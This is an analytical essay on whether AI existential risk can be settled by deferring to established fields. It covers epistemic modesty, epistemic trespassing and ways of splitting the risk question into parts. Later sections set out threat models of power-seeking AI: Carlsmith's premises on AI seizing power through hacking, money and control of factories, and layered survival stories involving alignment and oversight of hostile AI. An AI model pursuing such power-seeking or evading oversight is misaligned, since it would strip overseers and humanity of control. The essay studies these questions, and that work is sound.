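# Dividing the AI risk question among established disciplines

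## The claim that AI risk has no experts, and the reply that it has several kinds

Leading artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether AI is likely to cause human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much to create the methods behind modern AI, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 50%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton, dismisses the danger. *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites both men and advises readers to assess the arguments on each side for themselves.

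On most technical matters, people defer to experts, adopting the experts' judgment in place of their own. Some people hold that AI risk instead calls for independent judgment, which means forming a view from the arguments and evidence without an expert verdict to rely on. Their reason is that no field is responsible for AI risk, where a field is a set of questions together with people who have the evidence and skills to answer them reliably. A common reply is that the question breaks into parts, and that machine learning, economics, computer security, decision theory and the history of technology each cover some of them. On this view, a person can defer to each field on its own part and then combine the answers, a procedure called piecewise deference below.

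### Modesty and the choice of experts

The dispute matters most to someone who accepts epistemic modesty, the view that one's own opinion deserves no extra weight for being one's own. On this view, expert consensus should usually settle what one believes. Lewis (2017) argues for a strong version in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Suppose that Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees and have told each other every argument they know about whether a certain tree is an oak. Adam still puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. A bystander who knows only this has no reason to favour either of them and should say 0.6. Adam and Beatrice know everything the bystander knows about how reliable they each are, so Lewis concludes that they should say 0.6 as well. If one of them knew far more than the other, both should settle close to the better-informed person's estimate.

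Lewis turns this into a working rule. The rule is to find the plausible class of experts on a question, believe their answer if they converge on one, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. One's own impression of the arguments plays no part. Lewis still wants people to think for themselves, since otherwise nobody would discover anything. He separates the probability a person reaches by their own lights from the probability they hold all things considered, and applies modesty only to the second.

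The instruction to find the experts is hard to follow when it isn't clear which field a question belongs to. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones were on the way. Most explosives specialists would have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To know which group to believe, the person would have had to see that the question was about physics, and they couldn't have learned that from an expert consensus. Lewis concedes that modesty requires at least some prior sense of what a topic is about and who is good at it.

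Lewis and Oliver Habryka discussed the same difficulty publicly in 2018. Lewis used the existence of God as an example. Theologians mostly affirm it, philosophers in general mostly deny it, and philosophers of religion, who spend the most time on the arguments, mostly affirm it. Lewis admits that anyone free to choose which group counts as the experts can pick the one that gives the answer they already wanted. Habryka added that superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, often beat specialists at predicting events in the specialists' own fields. Lewis replied that a modest person should then follow whoever has the better record. That is a fair answer where a record exists, but nobody can have one on the whole question of AI catastrophe, because the event would happen once and leave few people to assess the forecasts.

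### Karnofsky's argument that the question has no field

Lewis's rule has no obvious application if no class of experts exists. Karnofsky (2021), in *AI timelines*, argued that this is roughly the situation with forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He wrote that no robust expert consensus backed such claims because the topics "simply have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them".

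The evidence he offered was a list of the questions that his organisation's technical reports had needed to answer. Karnofsky himself tagged each one with the disciplines it draws on:

| Question | Disciplines |
|---|---|
| Are AI capabilities getting more impressive over time? | AI, history of AI |
| How do AI models compare with animal and human brains? | AI, neuroscience |
| How do AI capabilities compare with those of animals? | AI, ethology (the study of animal behaviour) |
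| What would it cost to train a large AI system for a difficult task, judging by past systems? | AI, curve-fitting |
| What should one estimate from only the years, researchers and money spent on AI so far? | Philosophy, probability |
| How likely is explosive economic growth this century? | Growth economics, economic history |
| What has hype about AI been like in the past? | History |

No job or credential covers all seven rows. AI researchers have some of the relevant expertise, but Karnofsky objects to relying on them alone, which he compares to relying on solar energy developers or oil companies to forecast climate change. Building a technology is different from forecasting its effects. He also doubts that the question suits an academic discipline. Political scientists study how governments and voters interact, but predicting who will win the next election is a job for something like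 the FiveThirtyEight model. Forecasting transformative AI seems to him more like predicting an election.

Karnofsky takes the list to show that no single field covers the whole question, while someone who favours the reply can point out that every row already names at least one discipline. These readings are compatible. But the list is incomplete for judging the risk of AI catastrophe. All seven rows concern how soon powerful AI might arrive or how much it might speed up the economy, and none covers whether such AI would escape human control. Computer security isn't listed either. A defender of the reply would need to add rows for the missing questions and name the disciplines that study them.

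Karnofsky gave three reasons against waiting for a mature field before acting. Transformative AI might arrive before the field does. Publicising the hypothesis is the best way to draw out a good rebuttal, if one exists. And anyone who always insists on expert consensus will be late to any important problem that experts have not yet taken up. He asks readers to investigate as far as is practical for them, and not to dismiss the hypothesis if the missing consensus is the only flaw they find, which in practice means judging it for themselves.

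*But experts don't all agree about the risks!* treats the division among AI scientists as the mark of an immature field and sends readers to the arguments. A strict follower of Lewis could accept all the facts and still decline to follow that advice, because Lewis's rule for a divided class of experts is to have little confidence in any answer. For a subject with no experts of its own, he recommends looking to more distant ones and asking whether a large number of reasonable people would agree with one's conclusion if they studied it. He speaks from experience, since he was then working on catastrophic biological risks, an area he thought had barely begun to form. So the absence of a field doesn't lead straight to independent judgment, even before anyone tries to split the question up.

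Karnofsky hoped that the absence would end, and researchers have since begun to ask large numbers of experts about AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which a panel of 272 experts from many countries answered the same questions over several rounds. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. But the study's examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a large enough financial fraud could meet the second of these. We can therefore learn little from the result about extinction or permanent loss of control. A panel is also easier to assemble than a field, because its members need only have opinions on the question, while a field needs a reliable way to answer it.

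### What the outside reviews showed

Open Philanthropy consulted experts from different disciplines on different parts of the question. Machine learning researchers reviewed its report on "biological anchors", which estimates when it will be affordable to train an AI model as big as a human brain. Another report, on the brain's computing power, drew on more than 20 conversations with experts, including neuroscientists. Economists reviewed the report on explosive growth, and academics who work on probability and uncertainty reviewed the one that starts from minimal information. Two further reports, on the long-run path of the world economy and on past AI forecasts, had no outside review. Karnofsky writes that some reviewers had significant disagreements with the reports, but that none of these disagreements seemed to involve a report contradicting a clear consensus of experts or of the literature.

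This is a much weaker test than deference. A claim can contradict a consensus only where one exists, so the less a field agrees on, the easier the test is to pass. Suppose three economists put the probability of some event at 1%, 5% and 30%. They have no consensus, so a report that gives 30% passes the test. A reader who deferred to the three by averaging their estimates would say 12%, and one who followed Lewis would add that no figure here deserves much confidence.

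In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) asked whether the world economy could grow by 30% a year this century, ten times its usual rate since 1900. The economist Benjamin Jones, one of the report's reviewers, praised it as balanced and clear in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, but called 30% growth "very unlikely", partly because the tasks that AI does badly would hold back the rest of the economy. He declined to name a probability but said the report's was substantially higher than his intuitions suggested.

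In an online reply to a critic, Davidson agreed that two of the reviewers, including Jones, thought explosive growth much less likely than he did. He still disagreed with them and published his reasons. He valued the reviews because he had worried about missing some big consideration, and now he knew instead that particular experts disagreed with him for particular reasons. That knowledge is useful, and many people who write about AI risk have never sought such reviews. But Davidson did not defer to the economists, since he kept his own estimate instead of moving it towards theirs.

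### Deferring by parts

The economist Tyler Cowen made the reply in a newspaper article, *Second-guess AI 'experts'* (Cowen, 2023), after Hinton had left Google and begun to warn about AI. He compared trusting AI researchers on this subject to the trust Americans placed in public health officials during the COVID-19 pandemic, when decisions also depended on economic costs that those officials had no training to weigh. He argued that AI experts are not the true experts on AI's broader implications. Predicting whether many AI systems would keep one another in check, for instance, would require advanced social and political science as well as computer science. In the same month, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) drew on the history of technology to argue that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

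Cowen's column also contains two difficulties for the reply. He says it isn't obvious who could produce such a synthesis in an age of specialists. He also thinks the debate depends mostly on people's prior beliefs, and he can't identify any experts on those. One of his appeals to outside expertise is weak, too. He observes that national security specialists have not resigned in large numbers to warn about AI and takes this as a sign of their opinion, but it might equally mean nobody had asked them.

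Lewis had already described a more orderly way to do this. He suggests being "immodest only for the web of belief, but modest for the weights". The web is the set of considerations that bear on a question and the connections between them, which a person works out using their own judgment. The weights are the probabilities attached to those considerations, and the person defers to experts on them. Lewis's example is early opinion on space travel. A modest person might have treated astronomers as the experts and believed them when they called it infeasible. Astronomers and the first rocket scientists agreed on the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but they disagreed about whether anyone could produce it, and astronomers had no special knowledge of that. Someone who had drawn the web would have seen that the disputed part was a question for rocket scientists.

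This is piecewise deference under another name. Lewis credits the idea to conversations with the researcher Eric Drexler and notes a drawback in a footnote. A Christian apologist could accept the scientific consensus that Jesus did not rise from the dead by natural means, add that the real issue is whether he rose supernaturally, and declare philosophers of religion the experts on that. The apologist defers to genuine experts on each part of the question, but has chosen the parts to get the desired answer. Lewis finds the overall balance of benefits and drawbacks hard to judge. Someone worried about AI and someone relaxed about it could each do the same thing, by assigning the decisive part of the question to the field most likely to agree with them.

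In the post *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, for example, a doctoral researcher tries to defer in this way. The writer doubts every candidate for the role of expert, because AI safety researchers chose their work when they were already worried about the risk, and many of the other scientists who comment on it have plainly not considered the arguments they reject. So the writer looks for agreement on parts of the question, and reports that many sceptics about AI risk concede much of what its proponents claim. Those concessions are a large part of why the writer's upper bounds are so high. The writer also fears that splitting the question might add to the confusion if the person doing it misunderstands the parts.

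The resulting estimates are extremely wide. The writer gives a 5% to 95% chance that AI matches or exceeds humans at tasks such as long-term planning and scientific research within 10 to 40 years. The writer's conditional probability of permanent catastrophe, meaning the probability if such AI arrives, is between 0.1% and 95%. Multiplying the two gives an unconditional probability of 0.005% to about 90% that such AI arrives in that period and leads to catastrophe, a range that excludes almost nothing. These estimates come from one person partway through a research project, so they don't show that deferring by parts must fail, but they do show that someone can do it conscientiously and end up with hardly any guidance.

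### The reply as an argument

Put in full, the reply has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The question whether AI will cause a catastrophe splits into parts whose answers together settle it.
2. Each part belongs to an established field.
3. On each part, a person should defer to the field that owns it.
4. The fields' answers combine into a verdict on the whole question, or at least into a useful limit on what a person can reasonably believe about it.
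5. Therefore the lack of a single field for AI risk gives people no general licence for independent judgment.

The first premise requires a decomposition, which is a list of sub-questions whose answers are supposed to settle a larger question, together with a rule for combining those answers. Karnofsky's table provides the list but no rule. Others have supplied both, including the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplies the probabilities he assigns to his premises about power-seeking AI. Hybrid questions, which take evidence or skills from two or more fields to answer, are a problem for the second premise, and most rows in Karnofsky's table have two tags. Davidson's response to Jones casts doubt on the third premise, because Davidson understood an expert's reasons and thought he had good grounds to resist them. The fourth premise could be false even if every field answered its questions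 well, because the answers might leave a range as wide as the doctoral researcher's, or combining them might require a further answer that no field provides.

The word "general" in the conclusion limits what a defender has to prove. Suppose that most parts of the question belong to established fields but one part belongs to none. People would then have to use their own judgment, or admit ignorance, on that part alone, and would still have to defer to experts on the others. How much freedom this leaves them depends on how much that part affects the total. The following sections test the premises, beginning with what it takes for a question to belong to a field.

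## When a question belongs to a field

Whether vitamin C cures colds is plainly a medical question. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, told the public that very large doses could cure the common cold and treat cancer. Medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as a model of the epistemic trespasser, someone who is competent to judge matters in one field but passes judgment in another where they are not. Deciding who is trespassing requires defining what a field is and who its experts are. The second premise of the reply, that each part of the AI risk question belongs to an established field, depends on the same definitions.

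Ballantyne defines a field by its questions alone. The questions of biochemistry make up a field, but so would a much narrower set, and a field needn't match any university department. A person is an expert in a field only if they have enough relevant evidence to answer its questions "reliably or responsibly", and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Experts can still leave some questions open and disagree with each other. Since any set of questions is a field by this definition, the question of AI catastrophe is one already, and the dispute is over whether it has any experts. The reply needs both questions that fall within a field and people in that field who can answer them.

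The words "or responsibly" allow the definition to include experts who are often wrong. Ballantyne counts Isaac Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken, because he had enough of the evidence and could evaluate it well. When the evidence is incomplete or misleading, even a flawless expert will miss the truth. So a question can have experts without anyone who answers it reliably. A layperson may still have no one better to follow, but has less reason to be confident in what the experts say.

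### Questions that need several fields

The idea of a hybrid question comes from Ballantyne, whose example is what caused the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on it. A question can become hybrid in three ways:

- The evidence needed to answer it comes from two or more fields.
- The skills needed to evaluate the evidence come from two or more fields.
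- Both the evidence and the skills do.

The dinosaur question is hybrid in the third way. Fossils and rock layers are evidence from different fields, and someone who can read both may still be unable to work out how a sudden shock would affect the climate. A question can also be hybrid when only one field works on it, so a discipline may lack some of what it needs to answer a question, even one it has always answered.

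Ballantyne's most detailed case is free will. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers treated it as a matter of conceptual analysis and tested definitions of freedom against imagined examples. Then neuroscientists and psychologists reported unconscious precursors of apparently free choices, and other researchers studied what influences people's reactions to the philosophers' examples. "Are we free?" became a hybrid question. The philosopher Al Mele responded by learning enough of the science to judge how it bore on the debate, but few others on either side did the same.

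Experts who don't want to learn a second field can retreat to a narrower question that lies wholly within their own, which Ballantyne calls the fall-back manoeuvre. For example, metaphysicians could stop judging whether humans are free and judge only whether freedom is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens. This narrower question is hybrid too, though it looks like pure metaphysics, because the evidence about people's reactions to imagined examples also bears on it, as does work in the philosophy of science on what laws of nature are.

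In piecewise deference, a layperson makes the same retreat on the experts' behalf, by cutting a hybrid question into pieces that each belong to one field. The free will case suggests that a piece may involve more fields than it seems to, but the retreat still helped there. The original question needed neuroscience, while the narrower one needed mainly other branches of philosophy, whose members a metaphysician can consult more easily. Ballantyne still recommends the retreat to experts who can find a question that isn't hybrid, but he objects to their assuming that they have found one.

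### Conditional assertions

In a footnote, Ballantyne describes another way for experts to avoid trespassing. They can argue that q follows if another field shows that p is true, without claiming to know p. He treats the whole conditional as part of the expert's own field. A structural engineer, for instance, can say that a bridge will stand if the geologists are right about the rock beneath it.

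Dividing a large question among disciplines requires conditional statements, because they let one field's answer serve as another's assumption. An economist could estimate how fast the economy would grow if machines did all of today's jobs, and leave others to estimate the probability that machines will do them.

But putting a question in conditional form doesn't guarantee that one field can answer it alone. The question of whether freedom is compatible with determinism is already conditional, since it asks whether people could be free if earlier causes fixed everything they did. Metaphysicians can tackle it without knowing whether determinism is true, but Ballantyne still judged it hybrid because the connection between determinism and freedom called for evidence from other specialists. The economist could also need evidence from other fields, because the question depends on roughly what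 the machines can do and what they cost to run, and the phrase "all of today's jobs" doesn't specify either.

*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that expert witnesses in court must avoid trespassing on other fields, and that they can't do so merely by adding that they aren't speaking as experts on some point. This disclaimer seems to fail because the witness still makes a claim about the other field, whereas someone who asserts only a conditional makes no claim about whether its condition holds.

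### Checks that an outsider can make

A layperson can't directly inspect an expert's evidence and skill. The philosopher Elijah Millgram worries that practical arguments now span fields whose members can't understand one another. In *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, Nguyen responds by looking for ways outsiders can still work out whom to trust.

The simplest way to check expertise is a litmus test, a sign of success that a non-expert can recognise. Anyone can test a self-described expert axe-thrower by handing over an axe and pointing at a target. Most fields offer nothing so direct, but some pass a test as a whole. Nguyen can't assess what an individual aeronautical engineer says, but trusts the field because planes don't generally fall out of the sky. That trust extends to the field's procedures for ranking its members, and through those procedures to individuals.

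Nguyen borrows the philosopher Philip Kitcher's idea of indirect calibration for fields with no test of their own. Nuclear engineering has an obvious litmus test and depends on theoretical physics, so a person who trusts the engineers has some reason to trust the physicists. Likewise, if the fields that rely on a body of theory begin to fail their tests, that can be a reason to distrust the theory. A few fields may be cognitively isolated, meaning they have no such links to anything an outsider can check.

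Litmus tests are useful, but they support trust only on the kind of question they test. Safe planes are good evidence that aeronautical engineers can design planes, but not that they can predict how many people will fly in 2060. Karnofsky draws the same distinction when he objects to relying on AI researchers as forecasters.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* raises a broader doubt about outsiders' judgments of experts. A layperson who trusts one expert over another because the second has a financial interest in the answer lacks the expertise to tell whether the first expert's interests are any less compromising, so choosing between them on this basis comes close to trespassing. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to choose between experts who disagree, but it matters less for Nguyen's test of whole fields, because it takes no training to notice that planes stay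 up.

### Four grades of ownership

With these definitions and tests, we can separate four ways in which a question may or may not belong to a field:

| Grade | Everyday example | What a layperson can defer to |
|---|---|---|
| Studied and settled | Do large doses of vitamin C cure colds? | The field's answer |
| Studied and disputed | Does raising the minimum wage cost low-skilled workers their jobs? | The spread of expert opinion |
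| Within a field's subject but not studied | Has one small town's new one-way system made its streets safer? | General findings from other towns |
| In no field's subject | Did an aunt mean her remark at a wedding as an insult? | No field at all |

Lewis cites a poll of 38 American economists who were fairly evenly divided on the minimum wage. A layperson who defers to them ends up with little confidence either way, rather than the certainty that people often take away from an introductory economics course.

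The question about the town's one-way system is different. It belongs to traffic engineers, who would know how to answer it by comparing accident records from before and after the change, but until somebody does that, they have no verdict for anyone to adopt. They can describe what happened in other towns, and residents should take that seriously. An engineer's hunch about this town is probably better than most people's, though a resident who walks through the junction every morning may have noticed something the engineer hasn't.

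People who say that a question belongs to a field could mean any of the first three grades. It is fairly easy to show that a question falls within the subject of economics or computer security. But under the reply's third premise, people should defer to the field that owns each part, and they can do so fully only if researchers in that field have studied it. Someone who makes the reply therefore has to point to the studies, not just name the discipline.

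Even on questions in the lowest grade, some opinions are better informed than others. Relatives who have known the aunt for decades have better evidence than a stranger, and a sensible stranger would ask them. A question also doesn't belong in a low grade just because it is hybrid. Scientists from several fields have long studied the dinosaur extinction together, and laypeople can defer to whatever those scientists agree on. So the second premise should allow several fields to own a question jointly, provided they actually work on it together.

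### Astronomers on space travel

It can be hard to tell at the time which grade a question has. The astronomers in Lewis's example had no special knowledge of whether anyone could produce the acceleration that space travel required, but some of them answered anyway. William Pickering, a prominent American astronomer, told a popular magazine in 1927 that the only feasible way to get to the moon was to look at it through a good telescope. In 1938, after Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion had frightened listeners, an American science news service tried to calm them by arguing that interplanetary travel was impossible. It said that even on Mars it would be difficult to reach escape velocity, the speed needed to get away from a planet's gravity. Astronomers could calculate that speed, but judging whether a machine could reach it required knowledge of engines.

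An outsider in 1927 who wanted to ask the rocket scientists instead would have struggled to recognise them as experts. Most were amateurs with little funding and had no simple way to prove their expertise. By 1941 the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had flown liquid-fuelled rockets at 700 miles per hour, less than 3% of the speed needed to escape the Earth. Engineers had a good theory of space travel by then, but nobody had shown that a rocket could go fast enough. Someone who divided the question correctly among the fields would have had good reason to drop the astronomers' confident denial, but would not have had enough evidence to be confident that space travel was possible.

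A later episode adds a third part to the question. According to a letter in Times Higher Education, Britain's Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called writing about space travel "utter bilge" in 1956 and went on to say that going to the Moon would cost as much as a major war. Woolley knew about the plans to launch small satellites and was objecting to the expense, though the story is often retold as a dismissal of space travel itself, shortly before the first satellite went up. Whether a government would ever spend so much was a political question on which an astronomer had no special authority. Someone who had split the question only into the acceleration required and the acceleration achievable would have missed this part.

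### How much the boundaries matter

Ballantyne thinks that experts who realise they are trespassing should usually become less confident. They might reply that the other field has no relevant evidence or skills, that their own evidence is conclusive, or that their skills transfer, but he finds that they can rarely justify any of these defences. The third defence is probably the most popular, and some evidence supports it. The psychologist Samuel Wineburg asked professional historians and high-school students to explain events at the Battle of Lexington, in the American Revolution, from fragmentary and inconsistent documents. Specialists in American history did best, but the other historians did better than the students because they knew to examine each witness's perspective and intentions.

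Those historians had only moved from one kind of history to another. Research on whether skills transfer between more distant fields is discouraging. In one study, experimenters asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, and about three-quarters gave a number. Ballantyne concludes that people without a track record in the new field should doubt that their skills have transferred.

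He does think trespassers can proceed by working with someone from the other field. If that colleague checks an answer and finds it sound, the trespasser's belief in it becomes more reasonable. Open Philanthropy's outside reviews were this kind of collaboration, although not all the economists Davidson consulted supported his answer.

Several writers doubt that crossing a boundary is the main fault. Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, argues that boundaries are only rough indicators of competence and that many crossings aren't trespassing. A family doctor can properly tell patients that there is no evidence that vaccines cause autism without being an expert in virology or epidemiology. A specialist in blood diseases might overrule a cancer specialist's plan for a bone marrow transplant because the patient can't get the nutrition it requires. This supports the reply, because it means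 that a question near the edge of a field can still have competent judges on both sides.

DiPaolo (2022) holds that trespassing is wrong because it abuses authority. Laypeople are vulnerable to experts because they can't easily tell when an expert has strayed outside their field, and the trespasser neglects that vulnerability. If this is right, the charge applies mainly to eminent scientists who use their standing to warn or reassure the public about matters outside their science. Private readers who make up their own minds about AI risk have no authority to abuse. They could still be wrong, though, and the reply's case for deference depends on who is likely to be right.

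In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley concede more to trespassers than most philosophers do, since they think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than their critics allow. But they argue that outsiders almost always lack a sense of how and to whom to defer, including which opinions to take very seriously and when to be cautious about dissenting. People acquire this know-how through long experience in a field. This is a problem for both sides of the AI dispute. Someone who judges the whole question independently lacks the know-how, but so does someone who divides the question and defers to experts on each part, and who therefore needs it in every field they consult.

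Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, argues against the idea that a field can own a question in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*. Ballantyne treats the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on the philosophy of religion, and Smith asks why philosophers should own questions about religion ahead of clergy or sociologists. Smith also thinks that outsiders bring benefits that Ballantyne ignores. In one study, researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make people more willing to wear uncomfortable safety gear, and each group came up with more novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own. But a novel suggestion can be useful even if it isn't likely to be right, and Ballantyne doesn't object to people investigating questions outside their fields as long as they don't hold confident opinions about them.

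Smith's stronger point is about "epistemic squatting", in which a group of people recognise one another as experts and keep outsiders from judging whether they are. He accuses string theorists of this, and also the "freshwater" school of macroeconomists, who in his view spent decades on models that bore little resemblance to reality and gave very bad advice during and after the 2008 financial crisis. Chemists avoid the charge because anyone can see that they make useful things happen, which amounts to a litmus test. If Smith is right, even a question that a field has studied and declared settled may not deserve the top grade, and a layperson needs some outside check before deferring. That check can come from other scholars. By Smith's own account, mostly scholars in neighbouring fields exposed both groups, and other economists had been debunking the freshwater models for years before the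 public heard about it.

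## Ways of splitting the AI risk question into parts

Nobody can defer to a field on part of the AI risk question until someone has divided the question up. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, offered a division that several later writers have built on. His argument concerns "APS" systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, so they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans. And they are strategically aware, meaning that their plans draw on a fairly accurate picture of what they would gain from having power over people. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he gave each a probability:

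1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion in total (65%).
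5. Some of this power-seeking will go far enough to disempower roughly all of humanity permanently (40%).
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, which means roughly that it will drastically reduce the value of the futures open to humanity (95%).

Every probability after the first is conditional on all the premises before it. The 40% for premise 5, for example, is the chance that humanity loses power if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Multiplying the numbers in order gives 52% after the second premise, 21% after the third, 14% after the fourth, 5.4% after the fifth and 5.1% after the sixth, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. Anyone who counts permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe in itself can drop premise 6 and use 5.4%.

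He asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% without changing the six premise probabilities in the report. Raising premise 1 to 100% would increase the product only to 7.9%, so he must have changed his mind about something else as well. Someone who defers to different fields on different premises would want to know what else changed, to see which field's evidence was responsible.

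### Matching the premises to fields

Carlsmith doesn't assign his premises to disciplines, but the reasons he gives for each number suggest who could best judge it:

| Premise | Field with the best claim | What else the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | Machine learning | The economics of paying for them |
| 2. Incentives to build them are strong | Economics | Whether useful work requires AI that plans (machine learning) |
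| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | Machine learning | How companies decide what to deploy |
| 4. Some do enormous damage | **No claimant** | Machine learning, economics and political science each cover a part |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | **No claimant** | Computer security, military studies and political science each cover a part |
| 6. That would be a catastrophe | Moral philosophy | What the AI systems would do with their power |

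Even the premises that a discipline claims mostly involve more than one field. Carlsmith's doubts about Premise 2, which sounds like an economics question, are technical. He thinks collections of specialised systems, none of which plans or understands power, might do most of the valuable work. An economist could say how badly companies will want the work done, but would need a machine learning researcher to say what kind of system can do it.

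Premise 4 doesn't belong to any one discipline because it depends on how people respond to earlier, smaller accidents. Carlsmith expects a good number of these, and he expects companies to have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But he is pessimistic about international cooperation and thinks the least careful developers will put pressure on the rest. Several disciplines study parts of this, but they don't study it together, so the premise doesn't belong to them jointly either.

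For premise 5, he lists eleven factors that would affect whether AI systems that seek power get it, including hacking, money, computing resources, control of factories, influence over people and the capacity for destruction. A computer security specialist can judge hacking, and an economist can say something about money. No established field studies whether all eleven together would be enough to overcome everything humans did to stop the systems. Yet raising the estimate for premise 5 from 10% to 90%, with the other five numbers unchanged, raises the total from 1.3% to 11.6%.

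Decision theory and the history of technology, two of the fields that the reply names, have no premise of their own here, but they bear on several. Decision theory is relevant to whether a planning system would tend to seek power whatever its goals were, an idea behind premises 3 and 4. History is relevant to whether people hold back from dangerous technologies, and Carlsmith mentions the decline of nuclear power after accidents and the avoidance of human cloning. A defender of the reply could therefore split the premises further until each of these fields had its own. The list can easily change. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises to its own closely related claims, one of which is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. That is a question almost entirely for machine learning.

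### Counting the ways to survive

Carlsmith's list consists of things that must happen for a catastrophe to occur. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, instead list ways in which humanity could avoid one:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
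- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** humans reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them.

Cappelen and colleagues treat these as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough. The probability of destruction is the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, it is one in ten thousand, and if each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. The last two cases differ by a factor of nine on each layer and by a factor of 6,561 on the probability of destruction. They argue that every layer faces serious obstacles, so that 90% for every layer is unreasonable and the risk is significant, say at least 5%.

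This does not confirm Carlsmith's 5%, because his premises concern the years up to 2070, while the four layers have to protect humanity for thousands of years. The two lists also cover different events. Cappelen and colleagues include a drastic, long-lasting fall in the human population, but they exclude a world in which AI rules and people still run their private lives. That world could count as permanent disempowerment under Carlsmith's premises.

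The change of list also changes who the experts are. Machine learning researchers have the best claim to expertise on the technical plateau and alignment, and computer security researchers have some claim to expertise on oversight. Political science now covers one of the four parts, the worldwide ban, whereas in Carlsmith's list it only contributes to premises that belong to no single discipline. Whether hostile AI could defeat humanity is no longer a separate question. Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" as having the capabilities required to threaten human survival, which moves most of the difficulty of premise 5 into a definition. A machine learning researcher who is asked about the technical plateau therefore has to judge what would threaten human survival, without being told that this is part of the question.

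Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but argues that giving every layer the same 50% chance overlooks how the layers depend on one another. The best tools for overseeing very powerful AI will probably be other AI systems, and Grossi assumes that those tools work only if alignment has succeeded. If oversight has a 50% chance of working and half of that chance comes from methods that use aligned AI, then oversight has only a 25% chance once alignment has failed, and the chance of destruction becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. A successful ban on research could also count as a crude form of oversight. If bans, aligned AI and other methods each contribute a third of the 50%, only the other methods' third remains once both the ban and alignment have failed, and the chance of destruction becomes 10.4%.

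These exact figures don't deserve much weight. They come from dividing probability equally among options when nothing favours any of them, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial, and a misaligned system might still help catch others. But the example shows how deferring to different specialists on separate parts of the question can go wrong. A security specialist asked only whether oversight will work might truthfully say 50%. The multiplication needs an estimate for oversight in a world where alignment has already failed, and giving that estimate requires some knowledge of alignment.

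A failed layer can also weaken the next one. Grossi imagines that a frightening accident leads governments to attempt a ban, and AI research loses its funding. Powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date because the researchers who would have developed them have moved to other work. The chance that oversight works then depends on whether governments attempted a ban, as well as on whether the ban held. Political scientists and security specialists would have to work on that together.

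### When survival is the narrow target

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks that a list like Carlsmith's has the burden the wrong way round. Writing as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI at more than 90% within our lifetimes. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human abilities across the board.) People had told him that he seemed to expect humanity to hit a small target called catastrophe. In his view survival is the small target, because it requires many things to go right:

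- The world has to be in a state where somebody can use AI to make things safe. At least one leading organisation needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out, without interference from governments or rivals.
- Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, which includes noticing every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it.
- The organisation that gets there first has to function well. It must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and to keep its technology from leaking.

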